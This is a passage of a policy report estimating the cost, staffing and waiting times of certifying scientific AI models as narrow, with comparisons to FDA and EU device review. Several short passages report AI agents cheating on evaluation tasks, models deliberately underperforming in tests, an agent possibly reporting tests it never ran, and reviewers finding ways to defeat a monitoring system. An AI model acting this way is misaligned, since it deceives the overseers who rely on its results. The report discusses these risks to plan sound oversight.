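The data would be a one-off expense that all later applicants would share. Text and code cost almost nothing to obtain, but the cost of simulations varies enormously. Ohana and colleagues' data on fluid layers that slide past each other took about 2,200 processor-core hours to generate, while eight simulations of merged neutron stars took about 1.2 million. At an assumed four cents per core-hour, those datasets would cost about $90 and $48,000, and a certifying body could choose the cheaper simulations.

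### A formula for the total

The computing cost of one certificate, C, is:

C = F + f × T

F is the computing needed to run the fixed suite, the tests that every applicant takes. T is the computing used to train the model, and f is the fraction of T that testers use for elicitation by fine-tuning. Elicitation is tied to T because a larger network needs more computing for each token it learns from. The formula treats F as constant, although large models need somewhat more computing to run than small ones.

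For a model without language, F is 960 H100-hours, or $2,400. For a model with language, the suite could consist of:

- question sets, at an assumed $1,000;
- eight passes through the agent benchmarks, at $6,400;
- tests that train the model, at $2,400.

These add up to $9,800, or about $10,000 (4,000 H100-hours). The $1,000 is towards the lower end of HELM's range because scientific language models tend to be small. Adding one run of PaperBench would nearly double the total.

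The cost of training follows from a figure that Scher and colleagues give, which is that 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days:

16 chips × 7.3 days × 24 hours ≈ 2,800 H100-hours ≈ $7,000

A run of 10^24 FLOP is a hundred times as large, so it takes 280,000 H100-hours and costs $700,000.

### How much elicitation to pay for

Nobody has measured f for a narrowness test, because nobody has run one. The draft agreement's limits on post-training indirectly suggest values for it, since testers should at least try what a developer could do to the model after certification. A developer may fine-tune a certified model with up to 10^22 FLOP without telling anyone, which is 1% of a 10^24 FLOP training run, and with up to 10^23 FLOP, or 10%, with approval. Scher and colleagues define post-training broadly enough that the second limit applies to new models as well as to those that existed before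 the agreement. Testers would need an exemption to exceed that limit. For the largest models, 1% and 10% are therefore natural choices for f.

The same reasoning does not hold for a model trained with 10^22 FLOP. Copying everything a developer could do in secret would mean using as much computing for elicitation as for the original training. This would serve little purpose, because a developer with that much computing could train a new general model from scratch and would need no approval for that either. Ten percent of the training computing comes to 280 H100-hours, which is within the range that RE-Bench allows for its seven tasks. The 10% figure is a judgement about what would be worthwhile, and no direct evidence supports it.

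| Training run | f | Elicitation (H100-hours) | Total without language | Total with language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 1% | 28 | 988 H100-hours ($2,500) | 4,028 H100-hours ($10,100) |
| 10^22 FLOP | 10% | 280 | 1,240 H100-hours ($3,100) | 4,280 H100-hours ($10,700) |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1% | 2,800 | 3,760 H100-hours ($9,400) | 6,800 H100-hours ($17,000) |
| 10^24 FLOP | 10% | 28,000 | 28,960 H100-hours ($72,000) | 32,000 H100-hours ($80,000) |

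The most reasonable central case uses 10% at the lower threshold and 1% at the upper one. Testing a model without language then costs $3,100 at the lower threshold and $9,400 at the upper one, and testing a model with language costs $10,700 and $17,000. Any fine-tuning of an untrained copy for comparison has to come out of the same elicitation budget.

### Why Epoch AI's training cost is higher

Epoch AI puts the cost of a 10^24 FLOP run in the "high millions of dollars", around ten times the $700,000 above. Part of the gap comes from the assumed chip speed. The lower figure uses half of the 8-bit peak, the optimistic speed that Scher and colleagues assume. At 30% of the 16-bit peak, the rate assumed earlier for the hypothetical weather model, an H100 does less than a third as much work per hour, so the run takes about 930,000 H100-hours and costs $2.3 million.

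Older hardware could explain another part. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a finding that the AI chip computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years. The same run would cost roughly $4.6 million on chips two years older. Higher rental prices, failed runs and preliminary experiments could explain the rest, although Epoch AI doesn't break its figure down.

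A certifying body wouldn't pay for the developer's old chips or failed runs, but its own fine-tuning might well run at the slower speed. For a model without language and with 10% elicitation, that would raise the total only from $3,100 to $4,700 at the lower threshold, but from $72,000 to about $234,000 at the upper one.

### When testing costs more than training

Testing costs more than training when C is greater than T. Rearranging the formula gives the condition:

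T < F ÷ (1 − f)

With f at 10%, the break-even point for a model without language is about 1,070 H100-hours of training, or 3.8 × 10^21 FLOP. For a model with language it is about 4,400 H100-hours, or 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is above the draft's lower threshold. DNABERT, a DNA model trained with about 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP, would take roughly 31 H100-hours to train at the speed Scher and colleagues assume, and cost $77. Running the fixed suite would cost 31 times as much.

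Most scientific models are small, so if a law required the full suite for every one, testing most of them would cost more than training them. The Well's protocol already requires 80 training runs to evaluate a design that its developer could train once in 12 hours. Hugging Face also cites Pythia, a family of 16 language models with 154 saved checkpoints each. Running a standard question set on all 2,464 checkpoints could cost more than training the models did.

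A laboratory could probably afford $2,400 for one important model. That cost would be a heavier burden on a student who trains twenty small models in a year and publishes one.

### How far testers can shorten the tests

Researchers have found that most questions in large question sets are redundant for comparing models. According to Hugging Face, HELM ranks models in nearly the same order with 100 to 200 times less computing. Another team replaced the 14,000 questions of MMLU, a widely used test of school and university subjects, with 100 carefully chosen ones and estimated the full score with an error of about 2%. The reduction is much smaller for agent tasks. Keeping only tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved cuts the computing by a factor of 2 to 3.5 without changing the ranking much. No general method shortens tests that involve training a model, because the training itself is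 being tested.

If all these savings carried over to certification, the question sets in the suite for language models would cost about $10 and the agent tasks $1,800 to $3,200, while the training tests would still cost $2,400. The whole suite would cost about $4,200 to $5,600, roughly half the original $9,800. The suite for models without language would cost the same as before.

Even that saving is doubtful, because a short test can rank models correctly and still get a pass-fail decision wrong. Suppose a certifying body refuses any model that scores above 35% on tasks outside its field, and three models would score 20%, 30% and 40% on the full test. If the short version is easier, they might score 28%, 38% and 48%. Their order is unchanged, but the body refuses the middle model, which it should have certified. If the short version is harder, the third model might score 32% and pass when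 it should have been refused.

Chance also makes short tests less reliable. A model that would answer 30% of all possible questions correctly will score above 35% on a random sample of 100 about 12% of the time. On 14,000 questions this would almost never happen. Choosing questions carefully reduces the error, but researchers chose the short sets by studying how general language models answer. A chemistry model that retains a little English might do well on quite different questions.

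Dropping easy tasks is especially risky in a test of narrowness. A model with weak general ability would succeed on the easy tasks first, so dropping them removes the tasks most likely to reveal that ability.

Some shortened tests don't even preserve the ranking. Starace and colleagues offer a version of PaperBench that roughly halves the cost by grading an agent's code without running it. But o1's scores on the short and full versions had a correlation of only 0.48, so one accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in the other. A safer way to save money would be to give every applicant a short question set first, then the full set unless the score is far from the limit.

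### Whether testing will get cheaper

The price of a given level of performance has fallen quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that it drops by a factor of five to ten each year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and AIME, a mathematics competition. In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier gave a range of nine to 900 for the yearly factor. The lower estimate is the better guide to test budgets because it compares the cost of completing a whole benchmark. Prices per token can mislead, since newer models often produce many more tokens to reach an answer. *The Price of Progress* also used almost ten times as many models per benchmark as Cottier and his co-authors had.

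More recent prices show how much the cost of a test depends on the model. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tested models on 555 tasks in simulated business software. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 80.7% of the tasks for $4.77, Claude Opus 5 passed 82.7% for $191, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the top score, 83.6%, for $16.12. Some companies were charging introductory prices, so these cost ratios may not last.

Buyers get most of these savings by switching to a cheaper model, but a certifying body can't, because it has to test the model the applicant submitted. Running a protein model with 15 billion parameters on the same tests will take about as much computing next year as it does now. The body could save money only on the models its testers use as tools. Starace and colleagues, for instance, cut the cost of grading one paper from $830 to $66 by replacing o1 with the smaller o3-mini, with almost no loss of accuracy.

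Tests of the most capable models have become more expensive. These models often do better the longer they run, so testers have to pay for more computing to see their full ability. Cottier expects that evaluating new capabilities thoroughly and promptly could cost millions of dollars a year. An effective moratorium would slow the rise in costs, because developers would stop producing stronger models that need harder tests.

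A moratorium could also slow the fall in hardware prices. If the computing power that a dollar buys kept doubling every two years, the $2,400 suite would cost $1,200 two years from now. But under Scher and colleagues' proposal, the Executive Council could limit the number of AI chips made each year. A tight limit could keep the price of an H100-hour from falling, or raise it.

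## The expert labour in one certificate and the supply of testers

Staff time would cost a certifying body several times as much as computing. The estimates below assume that reviewing one scientific model takes 20 person-days (of eight hours each) for a light review, 60 for a medium review and 200 for a deep one. At an assumed $1,000 per person-day, the reviews would cost $20,000, $60,000 and $200,000. Computing for a model without language costs about $3,100 at the lower threshold. Nobody has run a test of narrowness, so the only check on these figures is the labour that other kinds of evaluation have taken.

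### The work in one review

To review the university group's protein model, a reviewer would first have to read enough to confirm that the training code does what the application claims, that the data are amino-acid sequences and measured structures, and that the FLOP estimate is right. The reviewer didn't write the code, which makes the job much slower. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found this at METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents. They gave skilled outside contractors a handful of real problems from one of METR's code repositories, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. If the university group could check its own code and data in half a day, an outside reviewer would need 2.5 to 9 days at the same ratios, compared with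 the five days that a light review allows.

The reviewer then chooses tests, or writes new ones if the existing suite doesn't work with the model's inputs. Part of the time spent running the tests is waiting for the chips, but somebody also has to get an unfamiliar model working and find out why runs fail. According to Hugging Face, errors in the test environment occurred in roughly 40% of runs on two of the benchmarks in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

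Elicitation takes the most time because it has no natural end. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Indian Express, 2026) describes how testers at the UK AI Security Institute got hacking tips out of a new ChatGPT model in about six hours. Testers looking for a flaw can stop when they find one, but if they spend six hours on a protein model and find no general ability, they have learned little and could carry on for months. A certifying body would therefore have to limit both the days and the computing spent on elicitation.

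Somebody who knows the science must then interpret the results. Suppose the protein model learns to predict the strength of plastics faster than an untrained copy does. A polymer chemist might point out that proteins and plastics are both long chains of repeating units, so the model has reused what it knows about chains. Another might say that the two tasks have too little in common for that, and that the result is a sign of generality. The test score is consistent with both explanations. Finally, officials must weigh the evidence, write a decision and answer any objections.

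| Task (person-days) | Light | Medium | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading code, data and documents | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| Choosing or writing tests | 2 | 10 | 40 |
| Running tests and elicitation | 6 | 20 | 60 |
| Human comparison runs | 0 | 3 | 30 |
| Interpretation by domain scientists | 4 | 10 | 25 |
| Adjudication and appeal | 3 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 20 | 60 | 200 |

The split within each column is a judgement. A light review would suit a model that was trained from scratch on one kind of scientific data and can be tested with an existing suite. A medium review allows for a new design, a base model with broader abilities, or a score close to the pass limit. A deep review is for cases such as a large language model that its developer presents as scientific, and it includes time for an appeal.

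In October 2026 METR reported an effort close to these totals. One of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. At five working days a week, that is 30 person-days. The work covered a single question about a single system, so 20 person-days looks tight for a scientific model and 60 looks reasonable.

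No comparable figure exists for a biological model. Evo 2 is an obvious candidate because Epoch AI names it as one of the few biology-specific models whose developers assessed risks before release. Epoch AI's database records whether developers did such work, but not how many people or hours it took. Such experience is also rare. Only 2.3% of the 1,196 models in the database, about 28, came with a risk-related evaluation, and 68% of those were frontier language models. The developers of the other nine or so were looking for dangerous uses, not for breadth.

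The MIRI draft calls for joint approval by American and Chinese inspectors, which could raise the totals because neither government is likely to rely on the other's experts. If each used its own staff for the reading and the adjudication, a light review would take 28 person-days, a medium one 77 and a deep one 245.

### Human comparison runs

In a human comparison run, a person attempts the same task as the model so that testers can interpret the model's score. If an applicant's model solves 30% of a set of programming problems, that shows more ability if the problems would take a programmer two days than if they would take two minutes. These runs are useful mainly for models with language. Nobody can predict a protein's shape by hand, so testers would do better to compare a protein model with an untrained copy or with older software. For this reason the light review includes no human runs.

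METR's RE-Bench shows what a small set of runs costs. Hugging Face counts 71 attempts by experts at its seven tasks, and each attempt had a limit of eight hours:

71 × 8 = 568 hours = 71 person-days

This is about ten attempts per task. The 30 person-days in a deep review would cover ten attempts at each of three tasks.

Kwa and colleagues drew on a larger set of more than 800 runs, which took 2,529 hours, or 316 person-days. The tasks in 249 of these runs lasted only seconds, so nearly all the time went on the other 558. Of those, 286 succeeded. For most tasks, METR used only successful runs to estimate how long a person takes, so it paid for about 8.8 hours of work per success (2,529 ÷ 286). Some contractors seem to have failed for reasons unrelated to difficulty. METR paid bonuses for success and speed, which gave contractors a reason to abandon a hard task early for an easier one. METR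 also recorded their screens and audio so that staff could check for cheating, and the 2,529 hours exclude that labour.

Long tasks are the most expensive to measure, and METR has mostly had to estimate them. METR (2026) expanded its suite to 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. It had measured human times for only five of the 31. Suppose it wanted three successful runs for each of the other 26, half of all attempts failed, and every attempt took eight hours:

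26 × 3 × 2 × 8 = 1,248 hours = 156 person-days

The true figure would be higher, because some tasks take longer than eight hours and people often fail more than half their attempts at the longest ones. Estimates are good enough for research on trends, but a laboratory that lost its certificate because of a pass limit based on an estimate would have good grounds for an appeal.

A much larger effort took place in a biology laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and assigned them at random to two groups. One group of 77 could use language models and the internet, and the other 76 had the internet alone. Over eight weeks they worked on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. On average they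 attended 37 of the 39 four-hour sessions:

153 × 37 × 4 ≈ 22,600 hours ≈ 2,800 person-days

The participants alone therefore spent as much time as 14 deep reviews would take, although they were novices, whose time is much cheaper than experts'. The trial also needed an independent statistician, two coordinators to carry samples so that the assessors wouldn't know which group each sample came from, a three-member committee to decide who had attended enough to count, and an advisory board.

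All this work gave an unclear result. Only 5.2% of the group with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6% of the other group. Hong and colleagues had planned for 40.4% and 18.8% respectively. With so few successes, they calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also had to relax some criteria. On the second day they added an easier milestone to the first task. After the trial, but before they knew who had been in which group, they cut the required virus yield to a fifth of the original. The experts had misjudged how hard their own tests were, and a certifying body that did the same would have to decide whether to retest every model it had already refused.

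Hong and colleagues studied misuse, so their trial provides no direct evidence about narrowness, but it does show which human runs a certifying body can reuse. A programmer's time on a RE-Bench task can serve as the comparison for any number of later applicants. In the laboratory trial, participants used the AI models, so a new model would need a new trial, or at least a new group of participants. The participants also gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through, whereas a certificate for one version would require participants to use that version throughout. None of the three review depths includes a trial of this kind.

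### Work done once for a whole field

Many of the tests, comparison runs and pass limits can serve every model in a field. The average labour per model, L, is then:

L = v + S ÷ n

Here v is the work repeated for every model (20, 60 or 200 person-days), S is the work of building the field's test suite, and n is the number of models that use the suite before it needs replacing. The table assumes S is 500 person-days: 300 for writing and checking tests, 100 for comparison runs, and 100 for setting pass limits and training reviewers. The figure for comparison runs is between the 71 person-days for RE-Bench and the 316 for METR's larger suite. The other two figures are guesses.

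| Models that share the suite | Light | Medium | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 520 | 560 | 700 |
| 5 | 120 | 160 | 300 |
| 20 | 45 | 85 | 225 |
| 60 | 28 | 68 | 208 |
| 500 | 21 | 61 | 201 |

Sharing matters most for light reviews, where the suite can easily take more work than the review itself. It also saves more work per model in biology, where more models would use each suite. In the central estimate, 30 biology models a year exceed 10^22 FLOP, so 60 would share a suite that lasts two years, at about 8 person-days each. Another 30 models a year come from the other sciences. If they divide evenly among weather, materials, chemistry, physics and medical imaging, only 12 models would share each suite, at 42 person-days each. A light review would then take 62 person-days in all for a weather model, compared with 28 for a protein model.

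A certifying body could narrow this gap, because tests for ability outside an applicant's field don't have to be written separately for each field. It could give a weather model and a protein model the same test of whether they learn computer code quickly. If half of the 500 person-days went into tests that all six fields shared, the labour per weather model would fall from 42 person-days to about 23.

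Test suites also become outdated. METR revised its own within a year, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and changing 53, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring was faulty or a model could cheat. METR says the newest models already succeed at most of the tasks in the revised suite. A moratorium would slow the rate at which models outgrow the tests, but applicants would gradually learn what the tests contain, so the certifying body would have to keep writing new ones.

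Changing the suite can also change old results. METR measures a model by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. When METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on the new suite, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%, though neither model had changed. After a revision of this size, a certifying body would have to retest models that had passed by a small margin or accept that applicants in different years had faced different standards.

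### How many testers exist

The UK AI Security Institute is the largest government group with an available headcount, at roughly 100 employees, according to The Indian Express. *AI oversight*, an opinion article in Mint, puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million and that of its American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), at $10 million. METR named 25 technical staff on its website in November 2026. The European AI Office is not an entirely separate pool of testers, because it pays METR for technical help with assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

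These numbers give a rough ceiling on the reviews existing testers could complete. The table assumes 220 working days a year and counts half of the UK institute's employees and all of METR's technical staff as testers. It also assumes that CAISI spends half its budget on testers at $220,000 each.

| Organisation | Testers | Person-days a year | Light reviews | or medium | or deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
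| UK AI Security Institute | 50 | 11,000 | 550 | 183 | 55 |
| CAISI | 23 | 5,060 | 253 | 84 | 25 |
| METR | 25 | 5,500 | 275 | 92 | 28 |
| Total | 98 | 21,560 | 1,078 | 359 | 108 |

Everyone would have to drop their present work to reach these totals, and METR's record suggests that real output would be far lower. Between March and June 2026, METR published one risk report covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, one pre-release evaluation (of GPT-5.6 Sol), several reviews of companies' own risk assessments, and various research, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). At the November headcount, four months of work is about 1,800 person-days, enough in theory for 30 medium reviews. The comparison is unfair to METR because the risk report went far deeper than a medium review would. But a certifying body, like any organisation that evaluates models, would also have to build tools, recruit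 people and do research.

Funding is growing faster than testers can be trained. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The existing budget is £660,000 per employee, so much of it presumably pays for computing, grants and contracts. In the same announcement, the government set aside £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats. The lab will probably want to hire biologists who can work with AI models, as would a certifying body.

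Testers also need access to the models, and the UK institute depends on voluntary agreements with developers to get it. The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but that nobody outside the United States had been given access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to a letter the institute published in September. The MIRI draft would remove this obstacle by requiring states to hand over trained models.

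### Why language-model testers can't simply switch fields

Most of these people test language models, whose answers they can read. A genomics model returns strings of DNA letters or columns of probabilities, and a weather model returns grids of pressure and wind. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, explains that biological tools demand knowledge of both biology and computing because a user may have to choose the right tool for a problem, prepare the inputs correctly, write custom scripts, interpret technical outputs and connect several tools. A tester who gets the inputs wrong could underestimate the model and cause a false pass.

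The UK's AI Security Institute has some of this expertise. In October 2026 it published a study of open protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous sequences out of the training data. The study found that filtering works but that fine-tuning may undo it, so a protein model that looks limited when it arrives for certification might not stay limited. But the evaluations in the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which go back to November 2023, concern national security and public safety, so its staff have had little reason to learn how to judge a climate model.

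None of the organisations publishes a breakdown of its testers by scientific field. Assuming one in ten of the 98 testers could review scientific models, the ceiling would fall to about 2,160 person-days a year, enough for 108 light reviews, 36 medium ones or 11 deep ones.

Universities employ many more people with the right knowledge, but they are often the people who build the models, so independence rules would exclude some of them. Under its own strict rules, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, as its *Featured Research* page states, and refuses donations made by or at the direction of employees of frontier AI companies, although it accepts free use of the companies' models. A private certifier funded by applicants' fees couldn't follow the rule against payment. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) mentions that its staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard for the independence,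 access and transparency of outside evaluations.

In a small scientific field, such rules can exclude a large share of the candidates. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 people understand large weather models well enough to interpret the tests. If 30% have recently worked or published with the applicant, and 30% of the rest are building a competing model, 98 remain. If one in ten of those would give 20 days a year, the field has about 200 person-days of interpretation. That is more than enough for six large weather models a year, even at 10 days each. But in the central estimate, an average field outside biology produces about 400 models of all sizes a year, which would need 1,600 person-days at the light review's four days each.

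Choosing a reviewer from another country wouldn't always solve the problem, because many research groups collaborate across borders. A certifying body could ask reviewers to disclose their conflicts instead of excluding reviewers who have them, as METR does with conflicts it can't remove. But that would make it easier for critics to attack a particular decision.

### How much of the work AI could do

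One response to these shortages is to let AI do most of the testing, and it already does some. The UK institute's experts used an algorithm to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax, sending it thousands of questions and prompts until it did. Testers could automate much of the search for hidden abilities in scientific language models in the same way. AI might also make it easier for testers to change fields. The Frontier Model Forum cites recent evaluations in which AI agents could choose and operate several biological tools, at least for initial tasks.

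Epoch AI's biology database is an example of AI reading on the scale that certification would need. Epoch AI gives no error rate for the 1,124 entries that Gemini filled in without a full human review. The manual check of reported safeguards catches any that Gemini wrongly reported, but it can't catch those that Gemini missed. Omissions would matter more to a certifying body, because an AI reader that overlooked a large file of English text in a protein model's training data could cause a false pass.

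Measuring the error rate would take fairly little labour. If checking one entry took half an hour, all 1,124 would take 70 person-days and a random sample of 100 about six. If the sample contained no errors, the true error rate would probably be below 3% (the 95% confidence limit), which could still mean up to 34 faulty entries. Epoch AI told its models to support every extracted value with exact quotations from the paper. A certifying body could likewise require an AI reader to cite the line of code or the data file behind each statement. Reviewers could then check each statement quickly, although the citations wouldn't help them find anything the AI had overlooked.

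METR's 2026 *Progress Report* says that agents can complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided progress is easy to verify, but that they are weaker at strategic judgement and at anticipating an opponent. This suggests that automation will work better for writing a program to feed protein sequences into a standard test than for working out how a company might disguise a general model as a chemistry tool.

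METR also found that agents had cheated in some of their apparently successful runs on long tasks. It uses automated monitors to catch cheating, but METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) warns that capable models may deliberately underperform in evaluations. An agent that builds and runs tests for a certifying body could also cheat, for instance by reporting a test that it never completed. Automated monitors can help, but people would still have to check them, because the two people who spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring system found several new ways to defeat it.

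The table of tasks gives a rough limit on the labour AI could save. If AI halved the time needed for reading, writing tests, running them and elicitation, but left the other tasks unchanged, a light review would fall from 20 person-days to 13.5, a medium one from 60 to 40 and a deep one from 200 to about 138. If AI took over those four tasks completely, and nobody had to check its work, the totals would be 7, 20 and 75 person-days. The same staff could then handle only about three times as many models. Larger savings would require AI to interpret the science or make the decisions.

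AI could draft an interpretation, and a good draft would save a polymer chemist some time. But the chemist, or another named person, has to be able to defend the conclusion to the applicant. A named person also has to be able to defend the choice of pass limit, the decision to stop elicitation and the ruling on an appeal, because each involves deciding how much risk to accept on other people's behalf. An official with only an AI's verdict would struggle to explain a refusal to the applicant's government.

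## Calendar time, queues and whether every model can be tested

A medium review of one scientific model would take about five months from application to decision, even if a team of testers were free on the first day. With today's testers, a certifying body could handle the few models a year above 10^24 FLOP, and with about ten more testers it could handle the 60 or so above 10^22. Testing all 3,000 models in the central estimate would require an organisation at least the size of a large national regulator, and hiring and training its staff would take years.

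### One certificate on a calendar

The calendar below follows one medium review, which takes 60 person-days of work. The 65 days for the developer's answers are close to the average time applicants take in US medical-device clearance. The other durations are assumptions.

| Step | Calendar days | Would more staff shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that the application is complete | 10 | Yes |
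| Obtaining secure access to code, data and model | 15 | No |
| Reading code, data and documents | 10 | Yes |
| Waiting for the developer's answers | 65 | No |
| Running tests and elicitation | 30 | Partly |
| Interpretation by domain scientists | 15 | Partly |
| Written decision | 15 | Partly |
| Total | 160 | |

Access and the developer's answers take up 80 of the 160 days. If the certifying body doubled its staff and halved the time for everything else, the total would fall only to 120 days. Access is slow because a drug company, for example, will want a legal agreement before anyone opens its private data. Developers are slow to answer because they have other work, and a question about training data may mean they have to search a former student's files.

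A shortage of chips can also delay testing. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, elicitation that uses 10% of the training compute takes 28,000 H100-hours, which is 146 days on eight chips or 18 days on 64.

The table leaves out the training run, which under the MIRI draft falls between the inspectors' approval and the tests. It also leaves out appeals. A fair appeal needs new reviewers, and probably new tests, so it could easily add 60 days. If the tests wrongly failed 5% of narrow models, as in the earlier illustration, about 150 developers would have good grounds to appeal among 3,000 applications a year.

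While a developer looks for old files, the review team works on other applications, so it could finish 12 reviews a year even though each one takes five months. The number of reviews a team can finish determines whether a queue forms.

### How queues form

The simplest model of a queue has one team that reviews applications in the order they arrive. Applications arrive at random, and some reviews take much longer than others. If u is the share of the team's capacity in use, then:

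average wait before a review starts = u ÷ (1 − u) × average length of one review

When a review team works at 80% of capacity, the average wait is four times the length of a review, and at 95% it is 19 times. If each review takes a month of the team's working time, those waits are four months and 19 months. The wait rises steeply because a team that is almost always busy has no spare time to catch up when several applications arrive together or a review overruns. Moving from 95% to 80% takes about 19% more capacity and cuts the average wait by 15 months. To keep waits short, a certifying body would have to pay for reviewers who sometimes have nothing to review, which a finance ministry might well see as waste.

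The formula overstates the wait in two respects. If every review took exactly the same time, the average wait would halve. Sharing a queue would shorten it even more. With 20 teams drawing from one queue at 95% of capacity, the average wait is about three-quarters of one review, or roughly three weeks. But that works only if any team can take any application, and a genomics specialist can't review a weather model. If a body had one team for each small field, its average wait would be closer to 19 months than to three weeks.

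The formula works only while u is below 100%. Above that, the queue simply grows. Suppose a certifying body has 20 teams that each finish 12 reviews a year, and it receives 800 applications, slightly more than the 750 biology models in the central estimate:

- reviews finished: 20 × 12 = 240 a year;
- added to the queue: 800 − 240 = 560 a year.

After one year, a new applicant would join a queue that takes 2.3 years to clear. After three years, the queue would hold 1,680 applications, or seven years of work. At medium depth, these 20 teams would already need about 65 people, two-thirds of the 98 testers estimated to exist. The body would need 67 teams to keep pace and 84 to stay near 80% of capacity.

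If the law required certificates for models already in use, developers would submit years of past work at once. Two years' worth would be 1,600 models. Even 84 teams would have room for only about 200 extra reviews a year, so they would need nearly eight years to clear the backlog. The body could issue provisional certificates and call in the old models gradually, but scientists would be using untested models in the meantime. The MIRI draft mostly avoids this problem because it limits new training and leaves existing models in use.

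### Device clearance in the United States

Regulators of other technologies already review thousands of applications a year. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many medical devices through the 510(k) route, in which a company must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one legally on the market. According to FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*, the agency received 4,151 of these applications in the fiscal year ending September 2025. It spent an average of 104 staff hours (13 person-days) on each review. Reviews of novel devices with no equivalent on the market took 717 hours (90 person-days), and the main applications for high-risk devices took 2,077 hours (260 person-days). The 20, 60 and 200 person-days assumed for a scientific model therefore fall within the range that FDA spends on device reviews.

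FDA's figures also suggest that a certifying body needs many staff besides its reviewers. Multiplying the hours for each main type of application by the number received gives about 405 person-years of review. The whole device programme employed about 2,050 full-time staff, five times as many. The other work included answering requests for advice before an application (4,502 arrived that year), policy, computing, management and inspections. The programme cost $683 million and collected $420 million in fees. Its average payroll cost was $222,344 per full-time position, or about $1,010 per working day, close to the $1,000 assumed here for testers.

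FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) covers 3,966 of the 2025 applications, leaving out those that went through accredited outside reviewers. FDA had ruled on 3,377 of the 3,966 by the end of June 2026. Rulings took 141 days on average, about 76 with FDA and 66 with the applicant. The median was between 102 and 153 days.

Applicants account for most of the difference between a fast clearance and a slow one. FDA's share of the time ranged from 57 days at the 20th percentile to 90 at the 80th, while the applicants' share ranged from zero to 150. FDA aims to finish its part within 90 days and does so about 98% of the time. But it missed the goal for total time on the 2024 applications, averaging 139 days against a goal of 124, because that goal includes the days applicants spend preparing their answers. MedTech Dive reports that analysts at the financial firm BTIG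 estimate clearances took about 156 days in the first half of 2026, up seven or eight days.

About 1,550 applications were pending in June 2026, which is almost exactly what this pace of work implies and so doesn't indicate a backlog. If 3,966 applications arrive each year and each takes 141 days, about 1,530 will be pending at any moment (3,966 × 141 ÷ 365).

FDA developed a backlog during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it moved reviewers to emergency products. The number of applications that had been with the agency for more than 90 days rose from 10 to about 200, then fell once emergency applications declined and the reviewers returned to normal work. A certifying body with 20 specialists would be far more vulnerable to this kind of disruption, because a single urgent case could occupy several of them.

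Standardizing applications also seems to have helped FDA. In fiscal year 2023, it turned away 20.5% of 510(k) applications at the first completeness check. The next year it required nearly all applicants to use an electronic template, and the share fell to 5.4%, although the check itself also changed. A standard form for training code, data and FLOP estimates would be one of the cheapest ways for a certifying body to save time.

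Staff cuts can do damage that doesn't show up in review times. MedTech Dive reported that FDA's device centre lost staff in 2025 and authorised as many submissions as before, but published fewer policy documents. A certifying body under similar pressure might keep issuing certificates but stop updating its test suites.

### Device certification in Europe

European certification is much slower. In the European Union, independent organisations called notified bodies must certify all but the lowest-risk medical devices before companies may sell them. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) surveys all 53 notified bodies. By the end of February 2026 they had received 32,898 applications under the current medical-device law and issued 18,010 certificates. Subtracting one figure from the other does not give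 the backlog, because 9,724 of the applications asked for changes to existing certificates and one application can produce several certificates.

Most notified bodies need 13 to 18 months to certify a manufacturer's quality system, counting from the signed contract. When the certificate also covers a specific product, half need 13 to 18 months and about a third need 19 to 24. Reaching a signed contract usually takes less than two months but sometimes takes more than six.

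| | US 510(k) clearance | EU device certification |
|---|---|---|
| New applications in a year | 4,151 | About 4,400 |
| Output | 3,377 rulings on one year's applications | About 5,800 certificates in a year |
| Staff | About 2,050 in the whole device programme | About 4,900 assessors, who also cover diagnostic tests |
| Fees | $420 million for the whole programme | Each notified body sets its own |
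| Typical time | Median between 102 and 153 days | 13 to 18 months |

The European rates are the changes in the running totals between February 2025 and February 2026. They are approximate because some notified bodies changed how they count. With about 830 certificates for diagnostic tests included, the yearly output is roughly 6,600. The notified bodies had 4,897 full-time assessors at the end of 2025, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute. That is about 160 person-days per certificate, which overstates the work in a new certificate because the same people also process changes and inspect manufacturers that already have one.

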